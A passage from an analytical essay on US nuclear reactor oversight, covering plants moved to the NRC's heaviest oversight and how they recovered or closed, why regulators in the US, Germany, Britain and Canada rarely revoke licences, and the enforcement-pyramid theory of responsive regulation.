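The dates up to September 2005 come from the NRC's quarterly tables, starting with the *2Q/2000 ROP Action Matrix Summary*. Later entries come from scattered NRC pages, the trade press and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC. The last column follows the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026), which lists sites as operating or non-operating.

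| Reactor | Entered | Cause | Time until exit | Still runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2, New York | Spring 2000 | Red finding | Nine quarters | No |
| Oconee 1, South Carolina | Spring 2002 | White inputs open too long | One quarter | Yes |
| Cooper, Nebraska | Spring 2002 | White findings on emergency preparedness, open too long | Five to eight quarters | Yes |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio (0350) | Spring 2002 | Corroded reactor lid | About three years | Yes |
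| Point Beach 1 and 2, Wisconsin | Early 2003 | Red findings on safety equipment | Sixteen quarters | Yes |
| Perry, Ohio | By mid-2004 | White findings open too long | More than a year | Yes |
| Palo Verde 3, Arizona | Between late 2005 and 2010 | Further decline after a yellow finding | About ten quarters (estimate) | Yes |
| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska (0350) | 2011 at the latest | Numerous safety problems | At least three years | No |
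| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 and 2 | By September 2015 | Not established | Still above Column 2 in early 2017 | Yes |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | September 2015 | A valve fault left uncorrected | Still above Column 2 in early 2017 | No |

The table lacks exit dates for Perry, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim, and it may omit some reactors. Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama and Kewaunee in Wisconsin may belong in it, because their long-run ratings are as bad as those of several listed reactors. The two reactors at D.C. Cook are also missing from the NRC's tables for two quarters in 2000 and 2001, possibly because they were in the 0350 process.

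On this count, nine of the twelve reactors recovered and still run, and three closed. NRC (2026) listed five reactors in Column 2 for 2025, none of them from this list, and none in any higher column. Indian Point 2, one of the three that closed, had also returned to Column 1 by the autumn of 2004, so at least ten of the twelve got back there at some point.

Badly rated plants probably close more often than others, though the numbers are small. Three of the twelve have shut. Of the 106 reactors that the NRC rated between 2000 and 2023, at least eleven, or about a tenth, have closed, and at that rate only one of the twelve would have. Before 2000 the NRC kept a "Watch List" of plants that needed extra attention, and UCS notes that six of the fourteen reactors on it in January 1997 have since shut permanently. About 15 per cent of all American reactors closed over the same period.

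Leaving Column 4 did not always end heavy oversight. When Indian Point 2's red finding closed in 2002, the reactor moved only to Column 3, where it stayed for three more quarters. Cooper was back in Column 2 by mid-2004, but that May the NRC's Executive Director for Operations authorised the agency to keep treating it as a Column 4 plant. Cooper reached Column 1 early in 2005.

Perry is the real plant most like Marlow Bay. A pump in its emergency cooling-water system failed in 2003, then failed again in May 2004 because the operator's repair hadn't worked. Perry, Cooper and Oconee 1 all reached Column 4 because white inputs stayed open for too long. Under the 2026 rules, a plant with Perry's record could stay in Column 2, in which case it would not appear in a table like this one.

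### Palo Verde

UCS, usually a critic, praised the case of Palo Verde, a plant with three reactors in Arizona, in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, its review of the scheme's first decade. By its account, the plant's owner, the Arizona Public Service Company, at first refused to accept that anything was wrong and blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. After the plant's rating worsened, more inspectors came and found several more events of the kind the company had called isolated. As the ratings fell further, the owner replaced the plant's senior managers, and the new team stopped defending the plant's record and started to improve it.

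The NRC's tables support most of this account but not its timing. UCS describes early warnings that became stronger as the plant moved through the columns. But all three reactors were in Column 1 in the NRC's table for the last quarter of 2004 and in Column 3 in the next one. A single yellow finding on safety equipment, which the NRC made final in April 2005, had moved them two columns. The formal warning therefore came when the trouble was already fairly serious.

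Units 1 and 2 spent seventeen quarters in Column 3, according to *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* (2015) by David Lochbaum, who tracked reactor ratings for UCS for many years. If those quarters were consecutive, they ran from the end of 2004 to the end of 2008. Unit 3 fell further, to Column 4. Its average over 93 quarters is 0.12 of a column higher than its neighbours', which is equivalent to about eleven quarters spent one column higher. One of those quarters was in 2000, so Unit 3 probably spent about ten quarters in Column 4, provided the three reactors fared alike in later years.

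The recovery took four years, which is a long time for a case that UCS counts as the scheme at its best. Some of that time was presumably due to the owner's denial and to the NRC's rule that improvement must last before a plant can leave the heaviest oversight.

### Fort Calhoun

Fort Calhoun, a single-reactor plant in Nebraska, was mediocre for years before its long shutdown. It spent nineteen of its first forty quarters outside Column 1. In 2004 and 2005 the NRC kept it in Column 2 because its emergency power supply was unavailable too often, and an inspection finding pointed to the same fault.

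The reactor entered the 0350 process no later than 2011 and stayed there for at least twelve quarters while the operator corrected a long list of safety problems. It was running again by April 2015, when Lochbaum counted it as one of Nebraska's two operating reactors, but it had closed permanently by 2022.

The plant recovered in the sense that the NRC had enough confidence in the operator to let the reactor restart. But three years of repairs and inspections gained the operator only a few more years of operation. People living near the plant were safer either way, since a closed reactor is much less dangerous than a badly run one.

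### Pilgrim

Pilgrim, on the Massachusetts coast, was one of only ten American reactors to stay in Column 1 for all of their first forty quarters, but five years later it was in Column 4.

A blizzard in January 2015 knocked out two power lines and forced Pilgrim's reactor to shut down. Hours later an emergency cooling system failed, and one of the safety relief valves, which release excess pressure, also performed badly. According to Power Magazine's *Pilgrim's Woes Continue as NRC Increases Oversight* (2015), the NRC found that the owner, Entergy, could have prevented the valve problem. A valve had malfunctioned after a shutdown in February 2013, and Entergy had not corrected the cause. The NRC's regional administrator blamed continuing weaknesses in how Entergy found and fixed faults at the plant. After another unplanned shutdown in August 2015, the NRC moved Pilgrim to Column 4 on 2 September.

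The only other reactors in Column 4 at the time were the two at Arkansas Nuclear One, which Entergy also owned. One of them, Unit 2, had likewise spent its first forty quarters in Column 1. This makes Entergy a more plausible source of the trouble than the staff at any one plant. Although all three reactors had the same owner and the same level of oversight over much the same years, the Arkansas pair returned to Column 1, while Pilgrim was still above Column 2 in early 2017 and had closed by 2022.

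### Cost or safety

The NRC's lists don't include reasons for the three closures, so the main evidence is the order of events. Indian Point 2 had left Column 4 at least eight years before it closed. The neighbouring Indian Point 3 also closed, despite a better long-run rating than the national average, so safety ratings probably didn't decide the closures at Indian Point. Fort Calhoun closed after the NRC had let it restart, which also suggests a financial reason. Pilgrim is the most likely of the three to have closed partly over safety, because it was under heavy oversight shortly before it closed.

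Cost and safety are hard to separate as reasons for closing a plant. An owner may close one because it could never earn back the cost of an outage as long as Davis-Besse's, but the regulator's safety demands created part of that cost. A marginal plant can therefore close under escalated oversight without the regulator revoking its licence.

### What an average rating hides

*Reactor Performance* (2024), which Lochbaum compiled for the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, has the longest run of ratings. It gives each reactor's average column number from the last quarter of 2000 to the last quarter of 2023, leaving out quarters after a reactor closed. The average for all reactors was 1.22. LaSalle 1 in Illinois had the best possible average, 1.00, and Fort Calhoun had the worst of any reactor, 2.28.

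Fort Calhoun's score reflects both its shutdown and below-standard performance for most of the time it was running. In his 2015 count, Lochbaum treated a quarter in the 0350 process as equivalent to Column 5. If the later ratings do the same, the shutdown accounts for roughly half of the gap between the reactor's score and a perfect one. Without those twelve quarters, it would still have averaged between 1.6 and 1.8, depending on when it closed, and been among the ten worst.

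Three reactors have the same average, 1.76, but a regulator would want to handle them very differently. Davis-Besse's average comes largely from one long shutdown. Point Beach 1 spent sixteen quarters in Column 4, where a reactor can keep running. Kewaunee was outside Column 1 for 60 per cent of the first decade.

An average also hides whether a plant is improving or declining. Pilgrim's 1.69 combines forty quarters at 1.00 with remaining quarters that must have averaged well over 2. Anyone who checked the figure in 2010 would have seen a perfect score, and Pilgrim's real condition would have become clear only in later years.

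The averages leave out trouble that nobody noticed. Davis-Besse was in Column 1 every quarter from the scheme's start until the hole in its reactor lid was found, so its years of hidden corrosion improve its score.

### Did the oversight cause the recoveries?

Oversight may have helped Palo Verde recover by leading its owner to replace the plant's managers, though new managers are often offered as a rival explanation. If the owner replaced them because the plant had fallen to Column 4, the NRC deserves some of the credit for what the new managers did, but it deserves less if the owner would have replaced them anyway because a troubled plant was losing money. In UCS's account, the management changes came after the ratings fell, which fits the first possibility but doesn't rule out the second.

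A change of owner alone seems to be a weak remedy. Millstone, in Connecticut, was on the NRC's last Watch List in 1999 and has had a new owner since. UCS still ranked it among the thirteen sites with the most inspection findings from 2022 to 2024, with serious findings weighted more heavily. The NRC's ratings don't include what owners spent on repairs and staff, so nobody can use them to tell whether spending or inspection improved a plant.

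Luck also affects which column a plant is in. The column depends partly on how well people run the plant, and partly on which equipment happens to fail and whether an inspector is looking. Suppose a hundred identical plants each have a one in twenty chance in any year of failures bad enough for Column 4. About five would be in Column 4 this year. Next year, each of those five would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding such failures, even if the regulator had done nothing. The same effect makes the best plants look worse over time. Of the ten reactors with a perfect first decade, only three still had a perfect record four years later, and two of the others were in Column 4 by September 2015.

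Lochbaum's counts allow a rough test of how much of a reactor's record is luck. Over 56 quarters, or fourteen years, the average reactor spent 44 quarters in Column 1. Suppose all 104 reactors were equally well run, and each had a 44 in 56 chance of spending any given year in Column 1, regardless of its earlier record. On average, three or four reactors would then have a perfect record, and fewer than one would spend most of its years outside Column 1. Three reactors did have a perfect record, but seven spent less than half the time in Column 1. The calculation is crude, because findings can stay open for more than a year and neighbouring reactors often share them, and both widen the spread of results. Even so, it suggests that the best records owe a lot to luck, while the worst plants really were worse. Some of a Column 4 plant's later improvement would have happened anyway, but probably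 not all of it.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two reactors, Cooper and Oconee 1, that entered Column 4 in the same quarter under the same rule. NRC staff applied the full Column 4 measures to Cooper, including a confirmatory action letter in January 2003. Oconee 1 entered only after its operator corrected some past performance data, and the staff applied the milder Column 3 measures. Oconee 1 was back in Column 1 by mid-2003 but had fallen to Column 3 by the autumn of 2004. Cooper took longer to reach Column 1 but was still there in September 2005. This slightly favours the heavier measures, but it is only one pair of reactors, and the staff presumably treated Oconee 1 more leniently because they thought it was in better shape.

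Better evidence comes from the inspections themselves. At Cooper, inspectors found that the operator's analysis had missed some of the causes of its failures, so they kept the findings open. At Perry, they kept the findings open because the pump repair hadn't worked. Without those checks, both operators might well have closed the problems on their own records, as the manager did at Marlow Bay. The extra inspection caught mistakes that the operators had missed, but these cases don't show how much safer the plants became.

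### The NRC marks its own work

The table measures recovery by the NRC's own ratings, and the agency decides when each finding opens and closes. UCS argued in 2011 that shortages of inspectors influenced those decisions. Its evidence was that each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside Column 1 in an average quarter, even though the south-eastern region had about 50% more reactors than the western one. UCS also cited unnamed NRC insiders. According to one account, managers overruled staff who wanted a yellow finding and issued a green one because no inspectors were free for the follow-up.

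The regional pattern is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the regions' plants may have been about equally troubled. Nobody outside the agency can check the anonymous accounts. The NRC still has a conflict of interest, because when it closes a finding it also reports a success. Its rules guard against this to some extent. Before letting a plant out of Column 4, regional offices are to consider NRC and operator performance data, and whether new events at the plant reveal the same weaknesses.

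Column 1 has also become easier to reach. In an average quarter of the first decade, about 80 of 103 reactors were in it, compared with 90 of 95 in 2025. Nine current reactors picked at random would all have been in Column 1 about 60% of the time. The nine survivors can therefore no longer be told apart from ordinary plants by this measure, but that is a modest achievement when almost every plant is in Column 1.

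UCS's tally for 2022 to 2024 is a tougher test because it counts green findings as well as more serious ones. Its list of the worst sites includes 13 of the country's 54. The nine surviving reactors are at seven sites, and Davis-Besse is the only one of those sites on the list, with eleven green findings and five more serious ones. Three of the seven are in the NRC's western region, where inspectors write more than twice as many green findings per plant as in the south-east, yet none of the three made the list. The tally still depends on NRC inspectors, but it is the best sign that most of these plants improved and stayed better.

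### Evidence that would settle more

To separate the explanations, researchers would need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on the NRC's findings. The performance indicators meet that condition, but operators report them, and a 2006 GAO review cited by UCS found them green more than 99 per cent of the time. The underlying figures, such as how often emergency pumps fail when tested or how long repairs are delayed, would be more useful than the colours. They would need to cover several years before and after a plant enters Column 4.

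Dated records from the owners would help show whether the NRC's oversight led to changes in management and spending. If a board approved a larger maintenance budget before the NRC raised its oversight, the oversight can't have caused the increase, but it probably did if the board's papers cite the NRC's letter.

The most informative comparison would be with plants that only just avoided Column 4. Under the old rule on white findings left open too long, a plant could avoid it by closing a finding just before the deadline. Plants that just met the deadline and plants that just missed it would have been in similar condition, so a lasting difference between them could reasonably be attributed to the oversight. There may be too few such plants to give a clear answer.

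The 2026 rules will allow another comparison, between plants whose white findings once led to heavier oversight and similar plants whose white findings no longer do. The cut in routine inspections that year will make the results harder to interpret.

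## Why do regulators stop short of revocation?

Most of the American plants that entered Column 4 improved enough to return to routine oversight, so the NRC had no reason to revoke their licences. But a regulator can't know in advance which operators will improve. In 2007, Canada's regulator couldn't keep one reactor shut until its operator had met a safety condition. Revocation is rare for five plausible reasons: a shutdown already removes most of the danger, owners close bad plants themselves, the law makes withdrawal slow or costly, nobody else could run the site, or society needs what the plant makes. Critics add that regulators are too close to the companies they regulate.

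### A shutdown removes most of the danger

Suppose inspectors no longer trusted Marlow Bay's managers to run a reactor. Shutting it down would cut the heat from the fuel to a small fraction of its full 3,000 megawatts within hours, giving the crew far more time to react if a pump failed. Revoking the licence as well would do little more for safety, because the fuel would still need cooling. It might even make the plant less safe, because the people who know the pumps best would be working for a company with no future at the site, and the most employable would probably leave first.

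Davis-Besse fits this explanation. After workers found the hole in the reactor's lid, the NRC kept the plant shut for two years under a confirmatory action letter. This gave the NRC most of what revocation would have, since the reactor wasn't running and couldn't restart without its approval. Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was paying for the repairs and badly wanted to satisfy the inspectors, because it could earn back the cost of the outage only if the plant ran again. If the NRC had revoked the licence, FirstEnergy would have had much less reason to spend the money.

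When radiography companies lost their licences, the NRC didn't need them to stay, because somebody else could lock up their radioactive sources or drive them away in a truck. But these companies also had no electricity customers and little money for lawyers, so their cases can't show that the need for a caretaker is what protects reactor operators from revocation.

Suspension, however, leaves open whether the company should ever run the plant again. A regulator that suspends permission and waits is assuming, without being sure, that the operator can improve. That seems to have been right about FirstEnergy, but the NRC had to make the assumption in 2002, when it knew that the company had put production ahead of safety for years.

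### Owners sometimes close failing plants first

An owner under heavy oversight has to decide whether the plant is worth repairing. Suppose Marlow Bay needs $500 million of repairs and would then earn $60 million a year. If its licence has six years left, it will earn only $360 million, so the owner will close it. If the licence has twenty years left, it will earn $1.2 billion, so the owner will repair it. Regulators may therefore rarely have to decide whether to revoke an old plant's licence, because the owner has already closed the plant.

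The clearest example is Hamaoka, where Chubu withdrew its applications to restart the reactors after Japan's regulator said that it might reject them.

The American evidence is weaker. Of the three reactors that closed after the heaviest oversight, only Pilgrim closed soon after a period in Column 4. Even in that case, nothing suggests that the NRC would have revoked the licence if Entergy had kept operating the plant, since everything the NRC prescribes for a plant in Column 5 is meant to get it restarted.

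The explanation also depends on the owner needing to make money. A government may keep an expensive site open for decades because it needs the site for defence, medicine or cleaning up old waste.

### The law can make withdrawal slow or costly

In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, the German government decided to halt the country's oldest reactors for three months. The states hosting the reactors had to carry out the decision. On 18 March the environment ministry of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to close both reactors at its Biblis plant at once, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. The ministry was responding to the accident in Japan, not to anything RWE had done. Two months earlier, RWE had obtained permission to run the reactors until 2019 and 2021.

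RWE sued that April, and a court in Hesse ruled in its favour on 27 February 2013 (Schmitt, Gremmels and colleagues, *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*, state parliamentary questions about the legal costs). Germany's highest administrative court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal on 20 December 2013 (Gärditz, *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*). The order was unlawful because Hesse had not consulted RWE first, which the court called a "substantial procedural error" (World Nuclear News, *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). NucNet's *German court rules forced Biblis shutdown illegal* reported that the order had also lacked a proper legal basis.

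The final ruling, in RWE's favour, came 33 months after an order meant to last three months. By then parliament had passed a law phasing out nuclear power, and RWE's Biblis reactors had been permanently shut since August 2011.

RWE had put its losses from the shutdown at more than €1 billion for 2011 alone, but it then sued for €235 million in damages, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. Hesse had a reasonable defence against part of that claim, because one of the two reactors was already shut for maintenance when the order arrived and would have stayed shut until June.

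Two other utilities did worse than RWE. EnBW lost a claim for €261 million because it had announced in April 2011 that it would not go to court over the halt. E.ON, which had also waited three years to sue, lost a claim for €380 million (DW, *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*). In December 2016 Germany's nuclear operators told the main parliamentary groups that they would withdraw their suits over the three-month halt (Vogt and Heil 2016, *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an*), so RWE's claim probably ended without a court award.

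Germany paid much larger sums over the phase-out law. In 2016, the Constitutional Court upheld most of that law but found that the state owed compensation for investments operators had made expecting their reactors to run longer, and for electricity that some had a right to generate but no longer could. Under a contract signed in March 2021, published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), RWE received €860.4 million for lost electricity and €20 million for wasted investment. The four utilities received about €2.4 billion in total.

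These cases give regulators reason to be careful about withdrawing a licence, but not to rule it out. Hesse could have avoided the error that made its order unlawful by asking RWE for its comments before signing. A regulator with years of evidence that an operator's performance was declining would be in a stronger position than a state that shut a plant because of an accident on another continent. The €2.4 billion arose from a law that ended a whole industry, and the court found most of that law constitutional without compensation.

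American law supports the same conclusion. The grounds for revocation in section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act apply to "any license" (United States Code, *Revocation of licenses*), whether a radiography company or a reactor operator holds it. The NRC revoked Mattingly's licence within months of approving its new safety officer. A utility with a reactor worth billions would fight revocation much harder and for longer, so legal costs probably do discourage it. But the NRC has accepted legal fights before, and its staff were ready to issue an order on Davis-Besse that FirstEnergy could have challenged at a hearing.

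### Nobody else can run some sites

Shutting Sellafield would do little for safety, because much of the danger there comes from old waste and stored nuclear material. Somebody has to empty the old pond and silos, and the work depends on thousands of people who know what is in them. If ONR revoked Sellafield Ltd's licence and licensed another company, that company would have to hire the same workers. Revoking the licence at Aldermaston would be harder still, because the government won't let work on its nuclear warheads stop.

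At Sellafield and Aldermaston, the government changed who was in charge without changing the licence. In 2016 it ended a private consortium's control of Sellafield Ltd and made the company a subsidiary of a public body. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence took ownership of the company that runs Aldermaston. Both companies kept their licences, and ONR didn't have to revoke either one. Only the government, as the owner or the customer, can replace poor managers this way, so the option isn't open to ONR.

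A lack of other operators explains only a few cases. Several companies run power reactors in the United States, and plants there are bought and sold. The NRC could revoke Marlow Bay's licence and still expect another company to buy the plant, unless it was in very bad condition.

### Society may need what the plant makes

In 2007 the NRU research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, produced more than half of the world's medical isotopes, the radioactive materials doctors use to find and treat disease (Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass*). The most widely used, molybdenum-99, loses half its strength in under three days, so hospitals can't stockpile it. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, ran the reactor. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission regulated it and could suspend or revoke its licence.

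AECL shut NRU on 8 November for planned maintenance. According to the Federal Court's decision in *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009), AECL found during the shutdown that two cooling pumps were not connected to an emergency power supply, although the licence required it. An earthquake that cut the ordinary supply could therefore have stopped the pumps.

On 27 November AECL proposed restarting with only one pump connected. The Commission replied that this would mean changing the licence, which required a hearing and an adequate safety case. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December, confirmed on 6 December that it would wait for both pumps, and went back to the one-pump plan the next day. The Commission offered to speed up the hearing. On 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked for an immediate hearing to approve a restart, but AECL hadn't yet applied and said it could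 submit its case by the end of 13 December.

On the morning of 11 December 2007, the government formally directed the Commission to consider the health of patients who depended on isotopes. That afternoon it introduced a bill to restart the reactor, which became law the next day. Under the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-38* (2007), AECL could run NRU for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps, as long as AECL itself was satisfied that this was safe. The Commission kept all its other powers over the company.

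On 11 December, an MP asked Linda Keen, president of the Commission, whether it had studied the risk to human life of keeping the reactor shut down. According to openparliament.ca's *Bill C-38* (2007), she replied that the Commission understood the need for isotopes but that Parliament had given it a very clear mandate. She objected that the bill in effect let AECL regulate itself. Prime Minister Stephen Harper said independent experts had assured him that the reactor could run safely.

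According to a press account quoted by Siers-Poisson, Keen later testified that the risk of an accident without the backup system was one in a thousand, a thousand times the international standard. If that was a yearly figure, the risk over 120 days was about 1 in 3,000. MPs had also heard that patients would die without isotopes, but the Commission's job was to judge only the accident risk. All the parties supported the bill, some reluctantly. Claude DeBellefeuille, an opposition MP, later told the minister that her colleagues had chosen "the lesser of the two evils" and had never doubted Keen's competence (openparliament.ca).

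Parliament could reasonably make this decision. It acted openly and suspended only the conditions that prevented the restart, for a limited time. Elected politicians may be better placed than a safety regulator to decide whether the public should accept a risk in return for medical isotopes. But World Nuclear News' *Isotope producer is to restart amid controversy* reported that Parliament acted one day before AECL had promised to submit its safety case, and before AECL and the Commission had finished reviewing the interim plan.

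The government's treatment of Keen is harder to defend. On 27 December Lunn wrote to her that he was thinking of having her removed as president. He complained that the Commission had not changed its approach after the directive, although it had received the directive only hours before the government introduced the bill. She replied on 8 January with an eight-page letter and a 27-page account of events, and asked for an independent review. A week later the government removed her as president but left her as a member of the Commission. Lunn told a House of Commons committee that she had shown a lack of leadership during the shutdown. The government also argued that the Commission could have ended the crisis on its own initiative (World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*). The Commission did have the power to change a licence without a request, but it would still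 have needed evidence that one pump was enough, which AECL had not supplied.

Keen challenged her removal in court and lost in April 2009. Members of the Commission could be removed only for cause, but the judge found that its president served "at pleasure", so the government could remove her from that office as long as it gave her notice and let her respond. He also found that her letter adequately answered any suggestion of bad behaviour, and that the government's procedure would have been clearly unfair if the president had had the same legal protection as members. Keen had resigned from the Commission by the time of the ruling.

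Parliament overruled the Commission 34 days after AECL's reactor stopped, even though the Commission had only insisted on one condition of AECL's licence and nobody had proposed revoking the licence. A regulator that can't keep a plant shut for five weeks certainly doesn't have the power to close it permanently.

### Running a plant after revocation

Society needed NRU but didn't necessarily need AECL to run it. Congress allowed for this difference in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under section 188, in the text published by govinfo, the NRC can have a plant seized and operated after revoking its licence, on these conditions:

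- the NRC finds that "the public convenience and necessity", or its own production programme, requires the plant to keep running;
- it first consults the state or federal agency that has jurisdiction over the plant;
- the owner receives just compensation for the use of the plant, and can ask for a hearing about the payment.

The reference to a production programme dates from when the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated civilian plants and made material for nuclear weapons. The arrangement can last for as long as the NRC thinks necessary, or until a new licence takes effect. There is no known use of section 188, which is unsurprising because it applies only after a revocation, and no power reactor's licence is known to have been revoked.

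Section 188 would let the NRC keep Marlow Bay running for the public if it revoked the plant's licence, but not if it suspended the licence. So when the public depends on a plant's output, revocation could, on paper, do less damage than suspension.

Section 188 doesn't specify who would take possession of the plant or run it. The NRC has inspectors and engineers but no crews to operate a power station, so it would have to hire another company or Marlow Bay's own staff. Much the same people would probably run the plant after the revocation. The manager who closed the log entry about the misaligned shaft might be gone, which could help a great deal, but the shaft would still need to be realigned. The NRC would also be responsible for a plant it was supposed to inspect. It would come close to regulating itself, which is what Keen complained the operator would do at NRU.

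A power like Section 188 would not have solved Canada's problem either, because a new operator would have inherited the same unconnected pumps. Section 188 helps when the trouble lies with the company, but not when the equipment is unsafe.

### Are regulators too close to the industry?

Regulatory capture is the idea that an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The best evidence for it in American nuclear regulation comes from the Davis-Besse plant. The NRC's Inspector General blamed the delayed shutdown there largely on the agency's wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost, and a senior NRC manager invited the company to head off the staff's order.

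The reply to the capture argument is that a captured agency would avoid the actions that cost companies most, and the NRC has taken some very expensive ones, such as Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown. The commissioners also rejected the Inspector General's account of the delay before that shutdown. The NRC's revocations of radiography licences don't settle whether it is captured, because they might mean that it is tough where it can be or that it is tough on companies too small to have political influence.

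Regulatory capture explains why regulators act late better than it explains why they rarely revoke licences. An agency that wanted to protect FirstEnergy would have tried to delay or shorten the shutdown, because the shutdown cost the company money. Revoking the licence as well would have mattered less to the company once its plant was shut.

In Canada the pressure came from the government. Keen's agency enforced its licence against AECL, a state-owned company, and ministers removed her from her post. A witness for the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, argued before a parliamentary committee that the Commission should not report to Parliament through the natural resources minister, who was also responsible for AECL (evidence published by openparliament.ca). The witness had a point, since the government that owned the reactor also decided whether the head of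 the regulator kept her job. This is a different problem from capture, and choosing more independent-minded regulators wouldn't solve it, because Keen was already independent-minded.

### Unnecessary or unaffordable

A regulator may leave a licence in force because a milder measure removes the danger, or because the public would lose more than it gained from revocation, even if there is good reason to withdraw permission. It is hard to tell from outside which reason applies, because the regulator sends letters and adds inspections in both cases. Officials would also be unlikely to announce that they had kept a licence in force for the second reason.

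A long shutdown is the best clue to whether a region needs a plant. If people manage without it for two years, they could probably do so permanently. FirstEnergy had warned that shutting Davis-Besse early might reduce winter electricity supplies in north-west Ohio, but the region then went without the plant for two winters.

| Case | What happened instead of revocation | Was revocation unnecessary or unaffordable? |
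|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, 1987 | The NRC ordered a shutdown | Unnecessary |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | A two-year shutdown | Unnecessary |
| Pilgrim | The owner closed the plant | Unnecessary |
| Hamaoka, 2026 | Chubu withdrew its restart applications | Unnecessary |
| Sellafield and Aldermaston | Closer supervision, and a change of owner | Unaffordable |
| NRU, 2007 | Parliament overrode the regulator | Unaffordable, as even a short shutdown was |

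Biblis isn't in the table because the government took away the plant's permission to operate, first unlawfully and then by statute. Germany could afford this, in the sense that it closed both reactors and paid what the courts required.

Most of the power reactors are in the "unnecessary" rows, partly because an electricity grid can usually replace one plant with others. That stops being true when many plants fail together, as a US energy official warned after the hole was discovered at Davis-Besse. If inspectors had found similar holes in dozens of reactors, the NRC would have faced a choice much more like Canada's.

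Whether a country can do without a reactor also depends on what its government is prepared to put up with. In May 2009 a leak forced AECL to shut NRU again, this time for about fifteen months. Hospitals ran short of isotopes, postponed scans, and turned to other methods and suppliers. The shortage was bad, but health services got through it. In 2007 Parliament had decided that it couldn't accept a much shorter shortage, which, unlike the one caused by the leak, it could end by changing the law.

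## Does a sanction that is almost never used still influence operators?

No American regulator is known to have revoked a power reactor's licence for poor safety, so an operator whose safety is declining has little reason to expect it. The power to revoke could still matter if it made operators take milder measures seriously. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known version of this idea, as part of a theory of how regulators can get companies to obey the law without constantly punishing them.

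### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's measures in a pyramid. Persuasion forms the base because the regulator uses it most. Warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, and a plant shutdown or temporary licence suspension come next, with permanent revocation at the tip. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up when the company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once it does. The NRC has a similar range of measures, from routine inspection through letters and orders to a shutdown. But it moves a plant between columns of its Action Matrix mainly because of how much risk the plant's faults add, rather than whether the company cooperates.

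Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to start with persuasion, at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, partly because it costs less than going to court. Braithwaite had also interviewed managers in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and concluded that most care about money but also about obeying the law and doing their jobs well. Inspectors who treat such managers as cheats make them resentful and less willing to police themselves.

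Harsher sanctions are meant to influence both the companies that don't respond to persuasion and the others watching them. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He thought that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 per cent was credible.

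Revocation also removes owners who don't respond to threats at all. Nursing home regulators told Braithwaite about proprietors who went out of business rather than take orders from the government. Fines can't control owners like that. Revocation works less well for a reactor, because somebody still has to cool the fuel after the operator loses its licence.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the more severe a regulator's final sanction, the more the regulator can achieve by persuasion. They called agencies that combine great power with gentle methods "benign big guns", an idea they drew from a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group in the study, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, could take over a company or close it down but hardly ever did so. The study showed that great powers and gentle methods can go together but, as Ayres and Braithwaite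 acknowledged, it couldn't show whether the gentle regulators were effective. Agencies like these also tend to oversee a few large companies, which may be why they preferred to talk.

Braithwaite later narrowed the claim. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, he cited research finding that non-violent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and concluded that the big-gun idea fails as a general theory of how to influence people. The research is about rebellions, so it has little bearing on whether a utility fears for its licence.

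### A sanction too severe to use

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a regulator whose only real power is to withdraw a licence is weak. An agency that can only put a television station off the air can't punish ordinary misconduct, because the public would accept such a drastic penalty only for the most extraordinary offence. Juries act similarly when they refuse to convict because the sentence seems too harsh. The remedy is to add milder penalties, so that the regulator has a usable punishment for each level of misconduct.

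Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, doubted that regulators escalate sanctions step by step as the theory requires. An agency may stop at the milder sanctions because it lacks staff, evidence or political support. They also argued that some final sanctions, such as revoking a major utility's licence, can never be used, so even the threat isn't credible. They added that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to skip the milder sanctions and go straight to a severe one. For a reactor, this supports a strong power to order a shutdown, which removes most of the danger, more than it supports a power to revoke the licence.

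Their other examples came largely from fifty interviews at Britain's environment department. Its fisheries inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, and nobody could tell how many offences they missed, so they had no good way to know whether their threats worked. Nuclear inspectors visit far more often, but decline at a plant creates a milder version of the same problem. Marlow Bay's managers could cooperate in every meeting while the log entry about the misaligned shaft stayed closed.

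Baldwin and Black argued that regulators should consider a company's attitudes as well as its cooperation, along with the institutions around the regulator, how different enforcement tools fit together, how well the regulator's own scheme is working, and changes in any of these. This is sensible advice, but following it doesn't enable a regulator to use a sanction that it can't use in practice.

### When a threat is credible

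A threat is credible if the regulator would rather carry it out than back down. A severe punishment that the regulator is reluctant to impose may deter an operator less than a mild one it would impose readily.

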